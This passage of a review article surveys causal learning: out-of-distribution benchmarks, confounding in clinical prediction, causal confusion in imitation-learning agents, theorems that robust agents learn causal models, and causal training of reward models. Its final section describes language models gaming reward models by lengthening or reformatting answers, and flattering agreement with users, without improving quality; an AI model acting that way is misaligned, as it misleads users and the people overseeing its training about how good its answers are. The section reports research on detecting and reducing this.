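The subsets vary too much in size to support one conclusion about all the benchmarks. In PACS, the correlation between training accuracy and accuracy on the subset is clearly negative only for a small subset, though it is near zero for one that contains 60% of the images. In the chest X-rays, it is strongly negative for a subset that contains most of the images. OODSelect shows that better training accuracy goes with worse accuracy on these examples, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not test whether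 a predictor built on causes would do better on them.

They also tested vision-language models without training them on these data sets. For these models, the correlations on the selected examples were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because either both sets of images were new to the models or both may have been in the models' original training data.

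### Where causal and invariant predictors have won

Invariant predictors have done better when the interventions were strong and the variables were known. The light tunnel from earlier sections is one of the causal chambers, physical devices for testing causal methods on real measurements. In tests by Kostin and colleagues, ICP beat ordinary pooled training on the tunnel's sensor readings, but IRM did not beat it on the tunnel's photographs. Knowing the relevant variables seems to have mattered as much as the strength of the shift.

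Methods that enforce invariance can also do better in tests where researchers deliberately reverse a correlation. In the review experiments by Veitch and colleagues, for example, a penalty that matched the causal structure greatly improved accuracy after the relation between sentiment and label changed. Such tests show that a method can ignore a correlation that fails, but the researchers chose that correlation in advance.

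Nastl and Hardt say that, for naturally occurring shifts, the burden of proof is on those who propose causal methods. They point to two clinical tasks where earlier research suggests that such methods help: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.

In the pneumonia task, the correlation between asthma and survival can reverse without anyone designing a test to reverse it. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but the hospital sends them straight to intensive care, and only 5% die. A model trained on the hospital's records would treat asthma as a sign of low risk. If doctors used the model to decide who could safely stay at home, it would favour patients with asthma, who are in the most danger without intensive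 care. To avoid this mistake, a model has to separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment.

A new information system can cause a different problem by changing which patients have a test recorded. If staff used to record a certain test only for very ill patients, a recorded result would predict death whatever its value. Once the new system records the test for everyone, that correlation disappears, although the patients' illnesses are the same.

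Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on two image data sets. One is Terra Incognita, where OODSelect found that a quarter of the test images reverse the usual relation between training accuracy and OOD accuracy.

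## Can agents and language models learn causes rather than correlates?

The predictors in earlier sections estimate a target without affecting it. An agent's actions change what it observes next, which creates new spurious correlates but also gives the agent a way to test them.

### Imitation and the brake light

A common way to train an agent is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking from the light, which is an effect of braking, instead of from a pedestrian in the road. The same network drives better with the dashboard covered.

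Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames at a time, with 180 frames of driving in between, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. It therefore matches the driver in 99% of frames, but a car that follows it never starts to brake.

More recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking in those too. The correlation breaks only when the network is driving, because the light then depends on the network's actions.

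De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. One network saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

| Input | Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Human interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse, although the collision counts varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result when they added the expert's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case the copycat problem. Its method trains on recordings alone but has to assume the previous action is the spurious correlate.

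**Testing the candidates** is possible if the agent can act or ask questions. De Haan and colleagues train a single network while hiding random subsets of the features, so that it can act on any subset. They then choose a subset in one of two ways:

- **Querying the expert:** they find situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, and ask the expert what to do there. A driver who sees the light on and an empty road will not brake.
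- **Running the policies:** they let the network act on different subsets and record the total reward. A policy that relies on the brake light soon does badly.

To avoid trying every subset, they assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so they only have to estimate one number per feature.

In two control tasks, running the policies identified the right features within tens of attempts. A rival imitation method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on one of the tasks. Running the policies also helped in all three Atari games, whereas querying the expert did not. However, the reward shows which features make a policy work, and these may not be the features the expert used. Running the policies would also be dangerous in a real car, so the method is better suited to simulators.

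Like the earlier methods that failed on mixtures of rainfall and gauge readings, the method needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of one task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also assume separate features, but they intervene only on each run's starting state. Their method requires no expert queries, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert.

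### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must learn some causal relationships to cope with a wide enough range of new conditions.

In this setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Before each decision, the agent receives a description of how the environment has changed and must respond without retraining.

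The changes include all local interventions, random mixtures of them, and hiding some of the agent's inputs. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it. If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the utility's ancestors, including those the agent never observes.

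The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and each variable has finitely many values.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- We know the utility function.
- The probabilities and utilities are not finely tuned, which rules out coincidences.

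The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose closing a flood barrier costs 1, and leaving it open costs 4 if there is a flood. The best policy is to close the barrier whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 1/4. Let p be the probability of a flood if someone makes it rain heavily.

We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will make it rain heavily, and that otherwise someone will prevent any flood. The probability of a flood is then q·p. We raise q from 0 until the agent closes the barrier. If it does so at q = 0.5, then 0.5·p = 1/4, so p is 0.5.

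If someone keeps the weather dry instead, the agent may leave the barrier open even at q = 1, so we use a guaranteed flood as the alternative. If the agent switches at q = 5/6, the probability of a flood in dry weather is 0.1, because (5/6)·0.1 + 1/6 = 1/4. The two probabilities differ, so heavy rain affects flooding. We can recover the rest of the graph with similar questions.

We can estimate p less precisely from an imperfect agent. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent may switch at any flood probability between 0.225 and 0.275, so if we see it switch at q = 0.5, we know only that p is between 0.45 and 0.55. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

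The theorem limits what any training method can achieve. In the running example, an agent told that someone has set the gauge can't predict the river's height without knowing whether the river drives the gauge or the gauge drives the river. Observational data alone don't show which is true, so no method can guarantee a good prediction from them. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside transfer learning.

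However, an agent that knows the causal model need not predict only from causes. It would use both rainfall and the gauge while the gauge works, and rainfall alone once it learns that the gauge has jammed. The theorem is therefore compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that predictors using all features did best on real data. The environments in that data also differed in far fewer ways than the theorem requires.

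The theorem also does not show that ordinary training produces robust agents, or that an agent robust to only a few shifts needs a full causal model. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, further objects that real agents must detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is given a description of each change. Richens and Everitt reply in effect that known changes are easier to handle, so any knowledge needed for them is also needed for unknown changes. That seems right, but it leaves open how an agent would detect a change.

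The second objection is that the result concerns the agent's behaviour, not its internal structure. We can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's answers, but the agent need not store or consult one, since a huge table of correct decisions would also satisfy the theorem.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory.

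**New goals require less causal knowledge than new environments.** *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one fully observed environment. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can achieve goals made up of n steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible policy, we can recover P from its choices with an error of at most

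√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures, this is 0.1. For goals that the agent must reach with its next action, even perfect choices give no information about P.

To pursue its goals, this agent needs to know how likely each combination of rainfall and river height is after each action, but not whether the rain raised the river. An agent does need that causal knowledge if it has to cope with interventions on the rain. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that if an agent is competent at only some goals, its behaviour may fit several models of the environment.

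### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such text can include interventional data, because scientific papers report experiments. A model could learn from these reports how to experiment, and then discover new causes by running its own experiments.

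In one experiment, an agent learned only by imitating an expert. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the results, then used what it had learned to make one variable as large as possible.

In the training data, the variable D never affected the variable E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E, yet the agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the optimal ones than to those of simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

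This is consistent with the earlier result that observational data cannot determine the effects of interventions. The agent learned a procedure from passive data, but it learned about each new graph from its own experiments. The procedure no longer worked when the agent could only observe at test time. The driving recordings, by contrast, contain no experiments on the brake light and so no example of how to test it.

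In a second experiment, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

Explanations can also supply causal information that is missing from the data. In another task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the data couldn't show which of these mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about a single feature, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature.

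Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of such a task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve new cases in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

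These tests used small graphs without feedback loops and allowed few actions. The trained agents also had unlimited demonstrations by a near-perfect expert. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

A language model may also receive experimental results that conflict with observational data. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In each test world, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes the two negatively correlated.

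The model sees four records from a world and predicts Y after someone sets X to each of five values. Xun counts the answer as correct if the predictions rise with X, reversed if they fall and flat if they barely change. Three models with about 26 million parameters had the same training recipe but saw different kinds of record:

| Records shown | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
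| Two observational, two from experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four from experiments on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, because observational records alone do not determine the effect. But as the share of interventional training examples rose from 0 to 100%, the predicted effect of X more than doubled in size and still had the wrong sign.

The second row is more informative, because the model had experimental evidence and still often followed the correlation. Showing it four experimental records instead of two, alongside the observational ones, did not fix this. Removing the observational records fixed it without retraining, and the average predicted effect rose from −0.09 to +0.56 times the true one. The model had therefore learned to use experiments, but the observational records in its input interfered.

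Xun also varied the number of observational records while holding the number of experimental records at four. Of 37 worlds, the model was correct in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. In a separate comparison of 33 worlds, replacing the numbers in four observational records with zeros raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 25, so the content of the records affected accuracy, not just their presence.

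At 0.93 billion parameters, the model trained on mixed records reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where its output was readable (32%), compared with 3 of 50 (6%) for the model trained only on experimental records. The interference therefore persisted at this size. However, the experimental-only model was correct in only 14 worlds, down from 41 for the small model, because 33 of its answers were flat. Xun trained both sizes for the same number of steps and could not tell whether the larger one needed more training or a different recipe, so this was not a fair test of whether scale helps.

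The figure of 41 correct worlds also needs a caveat, because every effect in training and in the main test was positive, and a model could score well by predicting an increase by default. Xun checked this using worlds from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. The small model that saw only experimental records got the direction wrong in 24 of 27 worlds with a negative effect.

Xun then retrained the small models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. In worlds like those in training, the model with only experimental records predicted 0.74 of the true effect on average, so it could infer an effect's direction from experiments. The model with mixed records predicted almost no effect. On CLadder, both models were still biased towards positive answers.

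These models are tiny by current standards and were not trained on ordinary text, so the results may not carry over to the language models people use. The results do show that training on interventional data is not enough to make a model rely on it.

### Reward models that score length instead of quality

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores answers and is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer or better formatted answers, the reward model may score length or formatting instead of quality. A language model trained to get high scores can then raise them by changing the length or formatting of its answers without making the answers better.

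*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 outputs of a language model. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark in which many reward models had near-random accuracy on hard test cases that controlled for style.

A correlation between length and reward does not prove that the reward model responds to length, since longer answers may also be more accurate. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of an attribute on reward by asking a language model to rewrite an answer, changing only that attribute. The rewriter usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, so *RATE* has it rewrite the new version to restore the attribute, then compares the two rewrites.

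For example, suppose a positive tone adds 0.5 to the reward and correcting typos adds 0.3. If rewriting a negative answer as a positive one also corrects its typos, the reward rises by 0.8, which overstates the effect of tone. If we then rewrite the positive version as a negative one, both versions have corrected typos, and their rewards differ by 0.5. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add a separate amount to the reward.

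**Training on deliberate changes** uses the same idea to improve the reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome. A language model lists attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those attributes. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

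These rewrites are imperfect interventions, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences, such as length, without anyone having to list the spurious attributes in advance.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the accuracies on the RewardBench benchmark for a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares answers in pairs:

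| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six comparisons, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The gains were mostly in safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three.

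The evidence that Crome is less sensitive to spurious attributes is mixed. On reWordBench, which changes the wording of RewardBench examples or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome was also more accurate on the original RewardBench. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% between the two benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage seems to come from higher accuracy overall.

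Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 judged the picks. With four answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat that of the ordinarily trained model 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome's advantage held up even though having more answers gives a reward model more chances to pick one it overrates.

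Some of the gains may come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the extra examples. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's average was 85.2%, still above RRM's, but Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information inside the reward model, and reports that scores became less sensitive to answer length and to flattering agreement with the user. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for why one answer scored higher than another, tests them by changing the answers, and uses the biases it finds to build new training data.

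All of these methods depend on someone deciding which attributes ought to matter. If annotators prefer longer answers, length is a cause of their choices, and a method that perfectly recovered those causes would keep it. Crome leaves length out because it assumes that true quality depends only on the attributes its language model lists. Removing a bias can also lead to overcorrection, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) found to some extent in reward models trained to have no length bias.
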